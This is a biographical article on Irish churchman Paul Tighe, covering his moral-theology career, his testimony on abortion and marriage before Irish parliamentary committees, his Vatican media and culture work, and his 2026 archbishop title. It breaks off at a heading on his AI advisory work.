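# Paul Tighe: from Dublin moral theologian to Vatican culture secretary

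## How did a law graduate become a moral theologian and the Dublin archdiocese's head of communications?

Paul Tighe is an Irish Catholic archbishop and secretary of the culture section of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. Pope Leo XIV gave him the personal title of archbishop in 2026, an honour that raises a bishop's rank without giving him an archdiocese.

The Roman Curia is the central administration through which the pope governs the Catholic Church, and its departments are called dicasteries. Before a 2022 reform, some were called pontifical councils. A prefect usually heads a dicastery, and a secretary ranks next and runs much of the daily work. The Dicastery for Culture and Education has two secretaries, one for each section. Tighe trained in moral theology, the branch of Catholic theology that studies how people should act and why. Moral theologians ask whether an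 act is wrong and how much the person is to blame, since people sometimes do wrong in ignorance or under pressure.

### Law degree and seminary

Tighe, born in Navan, County Meath, on 12 February 1958 as one of six children, was already training for the priesthood when he studied law. According to the CV that accompanies the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference's *Irish priest appointed to senior Vatican post* (2007), he began at Holy Cross College, the seminary at Clonliffe in Dublin, in 1975, when he was seventeen, and spent his first year on foundational theology at the Mater Dei Institute of Education. He took a Bachelor of Civil Law at University College Dublin from 1976 to 1979, then studied philosophy at Holy Cross for a year, with no gap in which he could have practised as a lawyer. Short biographies tend to give the degree before the seminary, which wrongly suggests that he was a young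 lawyer who changed course.

In 1980 he moved to the Pontifical Irish College, a seminary in Rome for Irish students, and studied theology at the Jesuit-run Gregorian University. He became a priest of the Dublin diocese in 1983. For a year he was a parish chaplain in Ballyfermot, in west Dublin, and taught at the senior college there.

He went back to the Gregorian in 1984 for six years of postgraduate study in moral theology. The Archdiocese of Dublin's *Dublin Priest Appointed Bishop in Vatican Office* describes this as an assignment, so the choice of subject may not have been wholly his. The CV names no thesis or degree from the period. It does show that he stayed interested in law, listing constitutional theory and jurisprudence among his personal interests, along with a particular interest in where law meets ethics and politics meets religion.

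### Teaching, and the abortion hearing of 2000

From 1990 Tighe, who specialised in bioethics, taught moral theology at two Dublin colleges. He taught at Holy Cross, which trained priests, until 1999, and was still lecturing in 2007 at Mater Dei, an institute that prepared people to teach the faith. In 2000 he became head of a theology department. Georgetown University's *Paul Tighe* places it at Holy Cross, but the bishops' notice points to Mater Dei, which must be right because he had left Holy Cross the year before. While lecturing, he also did parish work as a chaplain in Rathmines from 1999 and in Cabra from 2004.

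He also advised the bishops as a member of their theological commission and bioethics committee. In 1996 he co-ordinated and helped write the archdiocese's response to the report of the Constitution Review Group, which had examined the Irish constitution for possible changes.

Web searches turn up no article or lecture by Tighe from his teaching years, though library catalogues may list some. The closest thing to an example of his reasoning is what he told a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, on 5 July 2000.

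The committee was trying to resolve a long dispute over abortion. Voters had put a right to life of the unborn into the constitution in 1983. The X case of 1992 concerned a suicidal girl of fourteen who was pregnant after rape. The Supreme Court held that the constitution allowed an abortion where the mother would probably die without one. A government Green Paper then set out seven options, ranging from an absolute constitutional ban to abortion on wider grounds than the court had allowed, and 105,000 submissions came in. According to The Irish Times' *Archbishop leaves Ahern with no easy way out*, the committee had almost finished its work when the Catholic bishops sent a note asking when it would hear them. The bishops had already lost much of their political influence because of scandal, according to the same report.

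Archbishop Desmond Connell of Dublin led a delegation of five that included Tighe as its moral theologian. When a member asked for a definition of abortion, Connell passed the question to Tighe, who replied that Catholic tradition distinguishes direct from indirect abortion and defined direct abortion as "a direct and intentional killing of an unborn child".

Connell would not endorse the Green Paper's absolute ban as it stood, because a ban on "abortion" without qualification might also cover indirect abortion. Bishop Laurence Ryan told the committee that the bishops wanted any treatment a sick mother needs to remain lawful, even if a side effect endangers the child. This position rests on the doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to do something with both a good and a bad result if the person has a serious enough reason, intends only the good result and does not use the bad one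 as the means to it.

Tighe never defined indirect abortion, and nobody asked him to in the remaining 90 minutes. An Irish Times opinion article, *Defining the undefined key in abortion debate*, criticised him for this. Its writer guessed that the term covers a termination that results from surgery done for another purpose, chiefly to protect the mother. But the writer argued that if the termination is necessary to save her, it is a means to that end, and Pope John Paul II's 1995 encyclical (a formal teaching letter) counts abortion willed as a means as direct. By this argument, no abortion would qualify as indirect and so be permitted.

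The objection is weak in the textbook case, where a surgeon removes a cancerous womb from a pregnant woman. Removing the tumour saves her, and the death of the foetus contributes nothing to the cure. The objection is stronger where ending the pregnancy is itself the treatment, as in the article's example of ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb. The Green Paper put these at about one pregnancy in 100, which the writer reckoned meant around 550 terminations a year in Ireland. Catholic moralists disagree about some of the procedures, and anyone drafting a law would have needed to know which ones the bishops accepted, but Tighe did not say in his answer.

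Tighe was more forthcoming on rape. According to The Irish Times' *Bishops have no wording for abortion vote proposal*, the Labour member Derek McDowell asked him whether pregnancy after rape or incest was a matter for individual conscience. Tighe said that the church taught that an abortion would still be wrong. McDowell objected that very many women, and the parents of girls who had been raped, would see it differently. Tighe agreed, and accepted that some of them would sincerely believe they had no better choice. They would be mistaken, he said, but "sincerity of conscience may excuse them from any personal moral culpability or fault". He did not accept sincerity as an excuse in law, because a life had been lost.

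The reply draws on moral theology by separating the wrongness of an act from the guilt of the person, so a woman may do something gravely wrong and bear no blame for it. Refusing to extend that excuse to the law is also less harsh than it may sound to a lawyer, since courts do not normally acquit people for sincerely believing that they acted well.

It leaves open McDowell's main question, which was why the state should enforce a moral judgment that many of its citizens honestly reject. When he asked this directly, Ann Power, a lecturer in jurisprudence on the delegation, answered that the state should reflect what reason discloses as wrong, and that every human being appreciates the value of life. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the sincere dissenters Tighe had just described. Nobody in the reported exchanges explained why, if reason discloses the wrong to everyone, so many thoughtful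 people miss it.

### Communications and public affairs under Archbishop Martin

Diarmuid Martin succeeded Connell as archbishop in 2004 and almost immediately asked Tighe to reorganise the archdiocese's communications office and set up its first Office for Public Affairs. Tighe had sat on the diocese's communications advisory committee since 2001, but O'Sullivan (2014) pointed out in *The Irish priest behind Vatican's digital miracle* that he was an academic with no formal qualifications in the field, and called him a close friend and confidant of the archbishop. Tighe said in 2007 that Martin had been a very good friend for many years. Martin seems to have chosen him more out of trust than for his experience, though he also praised Tighe's legal and theological formation.

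The sources disagree about his exact post. The archdiocese's later notices list him as director of the Communications Office from 2004 and date the Office for Public Affairs to 2005. The 2007 CV, which is closer to the events, lists him as director of the Office for Public Affairs from 2004 "with special responsibilities for communications", and the same notice lists Annette O'Donnell as director of communications. He may have held both posts at first and later handed one over. By 2007, he was "head of communications" more in the sense of overseeing the work than of answering the press every day.

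In communications, he managed the restructuring, oversaw the relaunch of the diocesan website and worked with O'Donnell to deal with local, national and international media. It is hard to judge how much he changed, because the notices don't describe the old or new structure or give staff numbers or a budget. They were also all issued by the church bodies he worked for, on congratulatory occasions.

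The staff of the Office for Public Affairs followed public debates, policy and legal developments in healthcare, immigration, bioethics, education and family life. They worked out what the church could contribute on each and kept in touch with other interested groups. The stated aim was to improve links between the diocese and government, public bodies and non-governmental organisations, in Europe as well as Ireland. The work was well suited to a moral theologian with a law degree and an interest in constitutional theory.

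The government also told parliament in December 2004 that it planned open and regular dialogue with churches and non-confessional organisations, along the lines of the draft European constitution (Oireachtas, 2004). The archdiocese's notices do not connect the new office with that plan, but if the archdiocese expected regular talks with ministers, it would have had reason to want such an office.

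On 21 April 2005 Tighe again appeared before a constitutional committee, this time speaking for his own office, to discuss the family. The Irish Times' *Constitution move on same-sex marriages rejected* reports that he argued a constitution not only regulates what has already happened in a society but also exists "to hold out for values which the society would aspire to". He thought that changing Article 41, which gives the family founded on marriage a special position, risked making that position meaningless. The All-Party Oireachtas Committee on the Constitution's *Tenth Progress Report* (2006) counts 7,989 written submissions and 16,143 petitions, the vast majority in favour of leaving the family articles unchanged, so the bishops were not alone in their view.

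This argument is about what constitutions are for and does not depend on scripture or church authority. Bishop Ryan had said something similar in 2000, when he wanted the right to life stated in the document on which the legal and political system rests. The argument has an obvious weakness as a case against same-sex marriage, because someone who thinks a constitution should express a society's aspirations could equally want it to express equality, and the argument does not show which aspiration to choose.

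The written submission that accompanied the hearing described marriage as exclusively between a man and a woman and rooted in creation. It also appealed to a natural right of children to have, normally, a mother and a father present in their lives. The submission came jointly from the archdiocese and the bishops' committee on the family, and how much of it Tighe wrote is unknown. Another priest, Timothy Bartlett, spoke for the bishops' committee and took the questions on divorce and children's rights.

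The largest problem facing the archdiocese in these years was the abuse of children by its priests. In March 2006 the state set up a commission under Judge Yvonne Murphy to report on how church and state authorities had handled a representative sample of allegations and suspicions against clergy between 1975 and 2004 (Dublin Archdiocese Commission of Investigation, 2011). The sample came to more than 320 complaints. In its report, published in November 2009, two years after Tighe had left Dublin, the commission described an archdiocese that had put secrecy, the avoidance of scandal and its own reputation first until at least the mid-1990s.

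In the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference's *Archdiocese of Dublin will fully cooperate with Commission* (2006), Martin renewed an earlier pledge to help the inquiry, said that the full truth had to emerge, and offered support to priests and staff who would have dealings with it. Some of his clergy disliked how he spoke about them. In *Archbishop 'Damaging Clergy' with Abuse Views*, Cooney (2006) reported that a Dublin priest, Gregory O'Brien, had complained that Martin misrepresented them on television. O'Brien said that priests did not mind standing aside when they faced an accusation, but objected to the publicity.

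The dispute over publicity was in some sense about communications, which were partly Tighe's responsibility. But searches found no statement by him about the inquiry and no evidence that he advised Martin on it. The 2007 CV does not list abuse or child protection among the subjects his office followed, or mention any role for him in handling complaints. The policy of co-operation is recorded as Martin's.

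Tighe received the title of monsignor in January 2007, and on 30 November Pope Benedict XVI named him secretary of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications in Rome. Martin announced the appointment to the Dublin press in person. According to McGarry's *Priest promoted to Vatican post*, he told the journalists that Tighe had learned about the media from them, so they could take some of the credit if he did well in the Vatican and the blame if he did not.

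## What did he do in the Vatican's communications office from 2007 to 2015?

Tighe started work in Rome in early 2008 as the second-ranking official of the Pontifical Council for Social Communications. *Pastor bonus*, John Paul II's 1988 law organising the Roman Curia, made the council's chief task to encourage and support the Church's work in the media. The council was meant to promote a Christian spirit in newspapers, films and broadcasts, watch over the standard of Catholic outlets and keep up relations with Catholic media associations. It also used World Communications Day, for which the pope writes an annual message, to remind Catholics that the media should serve the Church's mission. It did not run the Vatican's newspaper, radio station, television centre or press office, and it had to work closely with the Secretariat of State, the pope's central office for church government and diplomacy.

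Under the same law (Holy See, 1988), the president directs a council and acts in its name, while the secretary helps to manage its staff and votes at its meetings. Archbishop Claudio Maria Celli was president throughout Tighe's time there, so the council's public decisions were formally Celli's. The Irish Times' *Dublin priest Paul Tighe appointed bishop in the Vatican* reports that Tighe made trips to Africa, Asia and the Americas to advise church bodies on social media, and that he kept a low profile on many of the important projects he handled.

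In The Jesuit Post's *Pope Francis' Social Media Guru* (2017), Tighe said that his lack of training in communications became a strength because the council turned straight away to digital media, where everybody else was a beginner too. That was a little unfair to his colleagues at Vatican Radio and the Vatican Television Centre, who had been making short news videos for the web since about the middle of 2007, before he arrived.

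### YouTube, bloggers and a news portal

Those videos became the Vatican's YouTube channel, which opened on 23 January 2009. According to Glatz of Catholic News Service, the two broadcasters set it up with Google and planned one to three clips a day, with commentary in English, Italian, Spanish and German. It had more than 12,000 views and 500 subscribers within a few hours. Federico Lombardi, the Jesuit who ran both broadcasters, said material about the pope was already online in fragments and out of context, so it made sense to offer a trustworthy source.

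Tighe helped present the Vatican's YouTube channel. The Diocese of Cleveland's *New News Channel on the Holy Father (YouTube)* (2009) lists him beside Celli and Lombardi at the launch, which was also the press conference for that year's World Communications Day message. He told CNN, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Move over Obama, now the pope's on YouTube* (2009), that young people now had "direct access" to the pope's thinking and could share it with their friends. Viewers could comment and share links, but the Vatican did not let them rate the videos or embed them in their own sites.

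The council's next project was a meeting with bloggers, over whom it had no authority. On 2 May 2011, the day after the beatification of John Paul II, 150 of them came to the Vatican. The Pontifical Council for Culture proposed the meeting, and the two councils ran it together. According to National Catholic Reporter's *Catholic bloggers meet at the Vatican*, the councils sorted the applications by region, language and type of blog and then drew names. Religion News Service reported that Celli found the "aggressive language" of some bloggers astonishing, while Lombardi thought that bloggers voiced public opinion in the Church.

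Tighe was warmer about the bloggers when he discussed the meeting seven weeks later at a Catholic media convention in Pittsburgh. Gallagher (2011), in *Priest says Catholic bloggers 'an extraordinary reality' in Church life*, reports him saying that they had been so pleased to see each other that he felt the Vatican was "gate-crashing a party". He courted them partly because they could "reach places that we're not going to reach" if the Church gave them good material. Elizabeth Scalia, an American blogger who spoke alongside him, said that bloggers wanted support and occasional correction from bishops but did not want to take orders from them. By 2017 Tighe had more doubts. He told The Jesuit Post that Catholics online, especially in English, risked concentrating on their own quarrels, and he wondered whether an unbeliever who came across them would want to join.

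Benedict XVI opened the news portal News.va on 28 June 2011 by tapping an iPad. The site gathered stories from the Vatican's newspaper, radio, television, press office and other services, at first in Italian and English. He announced it with the first tweet by a pope, sent from the site's own account, which had more than 35,000 followers within a day. According to *Pope launches Vatican web portal, tweets the news* (Delaney and Thavis, 2011), Thaddeus Jones, an official of the council, coordinated the work, the Spanish agency 101 built the site, and Celli presented it to the press. The article does not mention Tighe. He probably supervised Jones, since managing staff was part of his job, but that is weak evidence for crediting him with the portal.

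### The papal Twitter account

Tighe had a clearer part in the pope's own Twitter account. During Lent in 2012, Vatican officials split the pope's Lenten message into 40 tweets and sent them from an account called Pope2You. Tighe said 30,000 people signed up. Claire Diaz-Ortiz, who worked with religious groups for Twitter, recalled in an interview carried by CathNews NZ that she then contacted the Vatican about an account for the pope himself. She said she found that officials there had already been pushing for one.

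They still needed Benedict's consent. According to Tighe, the pope asked whether this would let him reach new people with short messages of hope without much work on his part. When they said yes, he said he needed no further explanation and told them to go ahead.

The Vatican announced the account, @Pontifex, on 3 December 2012, and Benedict sent the first tweet on 12 December. The tweet came in eight languages, and The Catholic Register reported that the combined following had passed one million a few minutes earlier. Greg Burke, a media adviser at the Secretariat of State, promised that nobody would put words into the pope's mouth. Officials would send the later tweets, and Tighe said that the pope would approve each one. The Irish Times later described Tighe as part of the team that "promoted and instigated" the account, which seems about right. Vatican News' *Tenth anniversary of @Pontifex's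 first tweet* (2022) reports a following of 53 million, though most of that growth came under Pope Francis, who took over the account in 2013.

On the day of the first tweet, MPR News' *When the Pope tweets* (2012) complained that Benedict, like many latecomers, saw Twitter as a one-way medium. The complaint was fair, even though the Vatican had invited questions and expected the pope to answer some of them. Tighe said in 2017 that social media calls for an interactive style in which ordinary users take part, and a feed that the pope approves line by line allows little of that.

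In National Catholic Register's *Pope Benedict XVI on Twitter*, Tighe called the pope's account the "tip of the iceberg", with a mass of Catholic websites and personal blogs beneath it. He saw the pope's arrival on Twitter as an endorsement of the people already there in the Church's name and an encouragement for others to follow. On this view, those people would carry on most of the conversation. This was sensible, since no pope could reply to a million people, but it made the account closer to broadcasting than to the "dialogue with men and women of today" that Celli had promised.

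When reporters also asked about insults, Tighe replied that the real risk was being so afraid of them that the Church would "leave vacant a space" the pope's teaching could fill. He then committed to reading every reply to the account, and regretted it. There were thousands, and *A platform that encourages healthy conversation, spiritual support, growth and fellowship* describes a later talk in which he recalled that some came from a campaign to drive the pope off Twitter with obscene questions. In 2017 he was still arguing that Catholics who left because of the nastiness would be leaving the space to the trolls.

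### The 2012 essay on truth online

On 3 May 2012, seven months before @Pontifex opened, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published Tighe's essay *The challenge for the Church in a digital culture*. The essay discusses relativism, roughly the view that no claim is true for everyone. Tighe thought that society had widely accepted relativism without examining it, and that this showed particularly online. People there meet so much information and opinion, much of it contradictory, that they struggle to tell who has real authority or expertise. He wrote that they can end up in an "almost resigned acceptance" that "it is meaningless to speak of truth and objectivity".

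This would be a bad inference logically, because two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis and one can still be right. But Tighe was describing a kind of weariness, in which people stop trying to work out who is right and then talk as if nobody could be. This surely happens, though it is less clear that it is the internet's usual effect, since people who argue online often seem far too certain. Tighe came close to this point in 2017, when he said that digital technology sometimes radicalises existing differences. People whose views harden this way have not given up on truth, and they would need a different reply from people who have.

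In a keynote talk at Maynooth in the autumn of 2015, Tighe called social media "postmodernism on speed". In a later talk about the Twitter replies, he described postmodernism as the view that there is no real truth, that experience counts for more than analysis, and that no single story makes sense of the world. He also told the Maynooth audience not to think of the digital world as separate from the real one. In *The Church in a Digital Age*, Tighe (2016) argued that the most profound change was cultural, and that the fascination with faster and smaller devices could hide it.

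The Vatican's official position was more optimistic. In his message for World Communications Day in 2013, Benedict called social networks "portals of truth and faith". Asked about the message, Tighe told Vatican Radio that the pope had been reflecting for four or five years on new media as they emerged, and that these media were "a changing reality" (*World Communications Day message focuses on social networks*, 2013).

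Tighe's essay was about finding a language for the Church that suits the digital age. The trouble over authority makes this harder, because someone who cannot tell whom to believe will hear the Church as one more voice making assertions. His Jesuit Post interview suggests how he wanted the Church to respond. He said that people accept information from those they know, like and trust, and then build relationships with those whose information proves reliable. He therefore wanted Catholics to behave online as "good neighbors" who listen, spend time with people and, when appropriate, explain where their hope comes from. Their aim should be to support people more than to recruit them to a cause. He also thought that social media favoured pictures and video, and that Pope Francis did well there because he was direct, simple and visibly good-humoured.

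This is good advice for getting a hearing, but it does little to counter relativism. A kind and sincere Catholic gives a stranger a reason to listen, but so does a kind and sincere Buddhist or atheist, and a relativist can conclude that each has found what works for them. Tighe knew that sincerity does not make a person right, and had said as much about conscience to the Irish parliamentary committee in 2000. At some point the Catholic has to argue that the message is true, and then faces the problem of competing voices again.

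### The Patten committee and the end of the council

News.va had put the output of the Vatican's media on one page, but the offices behind it remained separate. Baker (2015), then British ambassador to the Holy See, wrote in *'Excellence' in Holy See communications* that critics had complained for many years about duplication and poor coordination, and that the past decade had seen a number of avoidable errors. Francis had begun a wider reform of the Curia in 2013 with the help of the Council of Cardinals, a group of nine advisers. On 9 July 2014, he made Tighe secretary of a new committee on the Vatican's media (Archdiocese of Dublin, *Dublin Priest appointed to new Vatican Media Role*, 2014). Chris Patten, a former governor of Hong Kong and former chairman of the BBC Trust, chaired the committee.

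The Vatican media committee had eleven members, six outside experts and five Vatican officials, according to RTE News' *Vatican plans to re-vamp media strategy*. GCatholic's *Committee for the reform for the Vatican Media* lists George Yeo of Singapore and the French Dominican Eric Salobir among the outsiders. The committee had twelve months to work out how the Vatican could adapt to changing media habits, coordinate its outlets better and save a substantial amount of money. O'Sullivan pointed out that it could propose reforms but not carry them out.

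The cardinals looked at an interim report in February 2015 and the final report between 13 and 15 April, according to AsiaNews' *Vatican media, culture, economy and protection of children*. O'Connell (2015) wrote that Tighe presented the conclusions to the cardinals at a meeting the pope presided over, presumably the one in April.

Pentin noted in *Vatican Creates Commission to Improve Communications* that the Vatican had not published the proposals by the end of that month. Patten described them in a lecture on 27 May. *America* quoted him as saying that no meaningful improvement was possible without "a complete integration of the existing media entities" and a single structure in charge of management, technology and finance. He also promised that none of the roughly 600 media staff would lose their jobs, so the savings would have to come from using people and money differently. The Archdiocese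 of San Antonio's *The Vatican's arduous task of communicating in the modern age* adds that the plan included a shared social media channel that would tailor material to each outlet and its audience. The committee wanted gradual change and had planned for "foreseeable opposition and resistance".

Tighe explained in the National Catholic Register's *Meet Bishop Paul Tighe, the Vatican's Media Guru* that separate offices were duplicating functions. The committee therefore wanted to "flip the operation" by having staff produce rich digital material first and then adapt it for particular broadcasters, which required one management and one budget. News.va had instead collected what each office had already made for its own purposes.

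Before putting the plan into effect, Francis set up a second commission on 23 April, with five members, to study the report and suggest how to implement it. Vatican Information Service's *New commission for Vatican communications* (2015) names its chairman as Dario Viganò, who by then ran the Vatican Television Centre. Lawler (2015), in *Has the long-overdue reform of Vatican media operations been sidetracked?*, wondered what this commission would do that the first had not. The question was reasonable, since nobody outside could read the report, but the delay was short. On 10 June, Vatican Information Service (2015) reported that the cardinals had unanimously approved the commission's feasibility study, with a four-year plan to merge the media bodies gradually and protect their staff.

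Francis created the Secretariat for Communication at the end of June and put Viganò in charge. The following February, Tighe said the reform was following the committee's plan and was "on the right path", though he had helped write the plan and the merger had barely started. The new secretariat absorbed several bodies, including Tighe's own council, the press office, Vatican Radio and the television centre. The council ceased to exist in March 2016, after Tighe had moved to the Pontifical Council for Culture.

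## When did he become a bishop, and what has he done in the Vatican's culture offices?

Pope Francis named Tighe a bishop on 19 December 2015 and moved him to the Pontifical Council for Culture as adjunct secretary, an extra post alongside the council's main secretary. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, ordained him in St Peter's Basilica on 27 February 2016. Francis promoted him to secretary of the council on 28 October 2017.

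Catholic-Hierarchy, a database of bishops, lists all three dates in its entry *Bishop Paul Desmond Tighe*. The Archdiocese of Dublin's *Dublin Bishop appointed to new Vatican Role* (2017) instead dates the ordination to April 2016. That must be a mistake, because the archdiocese published *Dublin Priest Ordained Bishop in Vatican* (2016) on the day of the ordination, in February.

In 2011, the year of the bloggers' meeting and News.va, Tighe was still a monsignor, an honorary title for a priest. He had risen to a higher grade of monsignor in January 2008 and held that rank until he became a bishop. The records show no appointment, in 2011 or any other year, as an auxiliary bishop, who helps another bishop run a diocese.

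### A bishop without a diocese

Every Catholic bishop holds the title of some diocese. A bishop with no diocese to govern, such as a Vatican official or a papal ambassador, becomes the titular bishop of one that no longer functions. Tighe is titular bishop of Drivastum, in what is now northern Albania. He has no cathedral, priests or parishioners there, and the title carries no duties.

Popes often make senior Curia officials bishops because these officials deal constantly with diocesan bishops, and it helps to hold the same rank. This is customary but not required. Tighe had been secretary of the communications council for eight years as a priest. According to GCatholic's *Recent Appointments in the Roman Curia*, Alessandra Smerilli, a nun, was secretary of the Vatican's department for human development until September 2026, when she became its prefect and a monsignor took over as secretary.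 So Archbishop Martin may have been right to tell the Archdiocese of Dublin that the appointment was a sign of Francis's personal appreciation of Tighe's work.

### From council to dicastery

When Tighe joined the council under its president, Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, its work included dialogue with atheists and agnostics because it had been merged with an office for non-believers. In a text published by the Holy See (2004), the council's president at the time recalled that Paul VI had set up a Secretariat for Non-believers in 1965, the year the bishops at the Second Vatican Council called atheism one of the most serious problems of the age. John Paul II later asked for a separate council for culture and joined the two in 1993.

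Francis's law reorganising the Curia, *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), merged the council with the Congregation for Catholic Education when it took effect on 5 June 2022. The resulting Dicastery for Culture and Education has a section for each subject. The culture section maintains relations with people in the arts, literature, science, technology and sport. It also helps bishops look after historic churches, archives, libraries and museums, follows the cultural programmes of governments and international bodies, and runs the dialogue with people who have no religion.

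The education section has more formal power than Tighe's culture section. It approves new Catholic institutes of higher education, clears people to teach theology, handles the recognition of Church degrees by states and hears appeals in these matters. The articles on culture mostly use verbs such as "promotes" and "encourages". Tighe's section can invite a film director or a physicist to a meeting but has no authority over either, and much of his work therefore depends on whether people want to come.

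Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, a Portuguese poet who had been the Vatican's archivist and librarian, became prefect in September 2022. Tighe ranks directly below him and may report to the pope in his place. GCatholic's *Dicastery for Culture and Education* lists Tighe as secretary of the culture section from the day the dicastery began. Archbishop Carlo Maria Polvani has been the other secretary since January 2025, and two undersecretaries rank below them.

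When a pope dies, prefects lose their posts at once under the 2022 law, but secretaries stay on to handle ordinary business. The new pope has three months to confirm the secretaries. After Francis died in April 2025, the law left the dicastery's routine work to Tighe and Polvani until the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May.

Francis also gave Tighe a part in choosing other bishops. On 13 July 2022 he named Tighe and Mendonça among fourteen new members of the Dicastery for Bishops, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Resignations and Appointments* (2022). The Independent's *Vatican names 3 women to office that vets bishop nominations* (2022) explains that the office vets candidates for bishop and oversees most of the Church's 5,300 bishops. Press coverage concentrated on the three women appointed, the first ever to join. The Roman Catholic Diocese of Saskatoon's *Pope Francis names three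 women to office that helps him choose bishops* (2022) notes that before the reform the members had been only cardinals and a few bishops.

Tighe was also a slightly odd choice because he has never run a diocese. Under the 2022 law, a pope who adds bishops to the cardinals on such a body should preferably choose diocesan bishops. The appointment was in addition to his culture post. The members discuss candidates in confidence, so outsiders cannot tell what difference he made.

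### The Church as a brand

In March 2017, while still adjunct secretary, Tighe spoke at South by Southwest, the technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. His panel, "Compassionate Disruption", also included Michael Hertl and Christoph Krachten, two Germans who worked in digital media for the Church, and Helen Osman, a former communications official for the US bishops. Catholic News Service's *Church has presence at convergence of interactive, film, music industries* (2017) traces the panel to years of talks between Osman and the festival, so the idea was probably not Tighe's.

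The title adapted a favourite word of the technology business, in which a new company "disrupts" an industry by upsetting how it works. Thousands of young people had come to Austin hoping to launch companies, some of them to win over investors. Tighe's version of disruption was to tell them they had worth whatever the investors thought: "God loves you and cares for you whether you pitch well or not."

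Audience members asked whether the Church, with one of the best-known names in the world, saw itself as a brand to be marketed. According to the Jesuit magazine America, Tighe replied that the Vatican was unlikely to define a Catholic brand online from the centre. He said that a Starbucks is the same everywhere, but churches vary from place to place in their music, language and liturgy, which he considered a richness. He preferred to find dioceses that communicate well and learn from them, though he saw some value in common standards and in "language that would work together".

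Less than two years earlier, he had helped plan a more centralised media operation in Rome. The two positions are compatible because the plan was for the Vatican's own offices, and merging those does not require dioceses in Kenya and Bavaria to communicate in the same way.

He also objected to measuring the Church's performance as a company would. The Church was on social media to speak of "something other than ourselves", he said, and performance data should not "block what God is trying to do". He accepted that it could learn from analytics and needed to be professional. He gave no example of a case where the data conflicted with the mission, so it is hard to know how this would work in practice. A diocese whose videos few people watch could say that God is working through those few, or it could make better videos. Tighe did not think that numbers were irrelevant, since he had cited the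 number of sign-ups for the Lenten tweets of 2012.

He joked that he was discussing new technology on behalf of an institution whose biggest announcement, the election of a pope, "is delivered by smoke".

### Unbelievers, comedians and film-makers

The council's work with non-believers continued while Tighe was secretary. On 28 May 2019 it opened a two-day conference at the Vatican with the University of Kent, fifty years after the Vatican held the first international conference on the social-scientific study of atheism. The Tablet's *Major unbelief conference held at Vatican* summarises the research presented there, which covered unbelievers in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, only about a third of them thought the universe was ultimately meaningless, and most believed in at least one supernatural phenomenon.

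The Tablet's article does not mention Tighe, so the conference can be credited to his office but not clearly to him. One of the findings is still relevant to his 2012 essay, in which he wrote that society had widely accepted relativism. The researchers found that most unbelievers endorsed objective moral values, at rates similar to the general population in their countries. If relativism were as common as he feared, it should have shown up among people without a religion. Someone can believe that cruelty is really wrong and still despair of finding the truth in an online argument, so the finding does not refute him, but it suggests that the despair is narrower than he implied.

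His part in two meetings between popes and entertainers is better documented. On 14 June 2024 Francis received more than 100 comedians at the Apostolic Palace, including Chris Rock, Whoopi Goldberg and Stephen Colbert. *Pope Francis to meet prominent comedians in the Vatican* (Castellano Lubov, 2024) says the culture and communication dicasteries organised the meeting together to "establish a link" between the Church and comic artists. America (2024) called Tighe "instrumental" in assembling it. Christian Today's *Chris Rock, Jimmy Fallon and other comedians meet the Pope* gives more of the credit to James Martin, an American Jesuit who had been chaplain to one of Colbert's television shows, and says Tighe helped.

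Both accounts may be right, since Martin knew the American comedians and someone in the Vatican had to arrange for them to meet the pope. Tighe said that Francis had told his office "to build relationships with the world of culture", as The Express Tribune's *Pope Francis meets with over 100 comedians at the Vatican* reported. Tighe also praised humour for "puncturing pomposity". But Jim Gaffigan, one of the guests, said the organisers had asked the comedians not to perform any material, and joked that they should not have invited comedians if they wanted that.

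Tighe's dicastery held a similar event for Leo XIV on 15 November 2025, this time with actors and directors. The Dicastery for Culture and Education's *Audience of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV with the World of Cinema* said the pope wanted to explore what artistic creativity could offer to the Church's mission and to human values. The guests included Spike Lee, Monica Bellucci and Gus Van Sant. The director Sally Potter liked Leo's defence of slow cinema and his view that films should not be seen only in terms of algorithms, according to Manila Bulletin's *Pope Leo XIV celebrates cinema with Hollywood stars* (2025).

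The guest list came together in only three months, and Tighe told Religion News Service that Martin and the director Martin Scorsese had been instrumental in getting the stars to attend. He told National Catholic Reporter that the process was "very random", since it depended on whom the Vatican could reach, but that it produced a very good cross-section of the world of cinema. It is hard to see how both could be true, because a list built through Scorsese and Martin, a well-connected American Jesuit, will lean towards people they know, and many of the guests were American or Italian. This matters little for a morning meant, in Tighe's words, "to show appreciation and to celebrate", but it would matter more if the dicastery wanted to learn what film-makers in general think of the Church.

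The two meetings show how Tighe's section works without formal power. It finds well-connected people, uses their contacts and offers a meeting with the pope, which few people turn down. Martin helped with both events, so at least one of these relationships continued after the first.

### The title of archbishop

On 21 November 2026 the Holy See Press Office announced that Leo XIV had given Tighe the personal title of archbishop. InfoVaticana's *León XIV hace arzobispo al vallisoletano García Macías* (2026) reports that the same bulletin announced the title for Aurelio García Macías, secretary of the Vatican's department for worship. Popes frequently grant it to secretaries in the Curia. García Macías received it six weeks after becoming a secretary, while Tighe had been one since 2017, first in the council and then in the dicastery. Tighe's fellow secretary, Polvani, was already an archbishop.

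Tighe now ranks as an archbishop and is addressed as one, but his titular see is still Drivastum and he does the same job under the same prefect. GCatholic's list of appointments has him becoming "Titular Archbishop of Drivastum", which seems to be only the website's shorthand and not a sign that the see itself rose in rank. GCatholic also listed Renzo Pegoraro, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, as "Titular Archbishop of Gabi", although the Holy See Press Office (2026) announced in March 2026 that he would be titular bishop of Gabi with the personal title of archbishop.

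News reports on the film-makers' audience, a year before the announcement, gave Tighe different titles. Religion News Service and Manila Bulletin called him an archbishop, National Catholic Reporter called him a bishop and CBS News (2025) called him a monsignor. "Bishop" was correct, and "monsignor" is defensible because Italians use it for bishops as well as for priests with the honorary title. "Archbishop" was wrong at the time, but it was an easy mistake because many secretaries in the Curia were already archbishops.

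## How did he come to advise on AI, and what does he say about it?

Tighe came to AI through private meetings between Vatican officials and technology executives. The Irish Times' *The Irish priest behind the scenes of the Vatican's work* (2026) calls him a link between Silicon Valley and the Vatican in a dialogue going back a decade.

### The Minerva Dialogues

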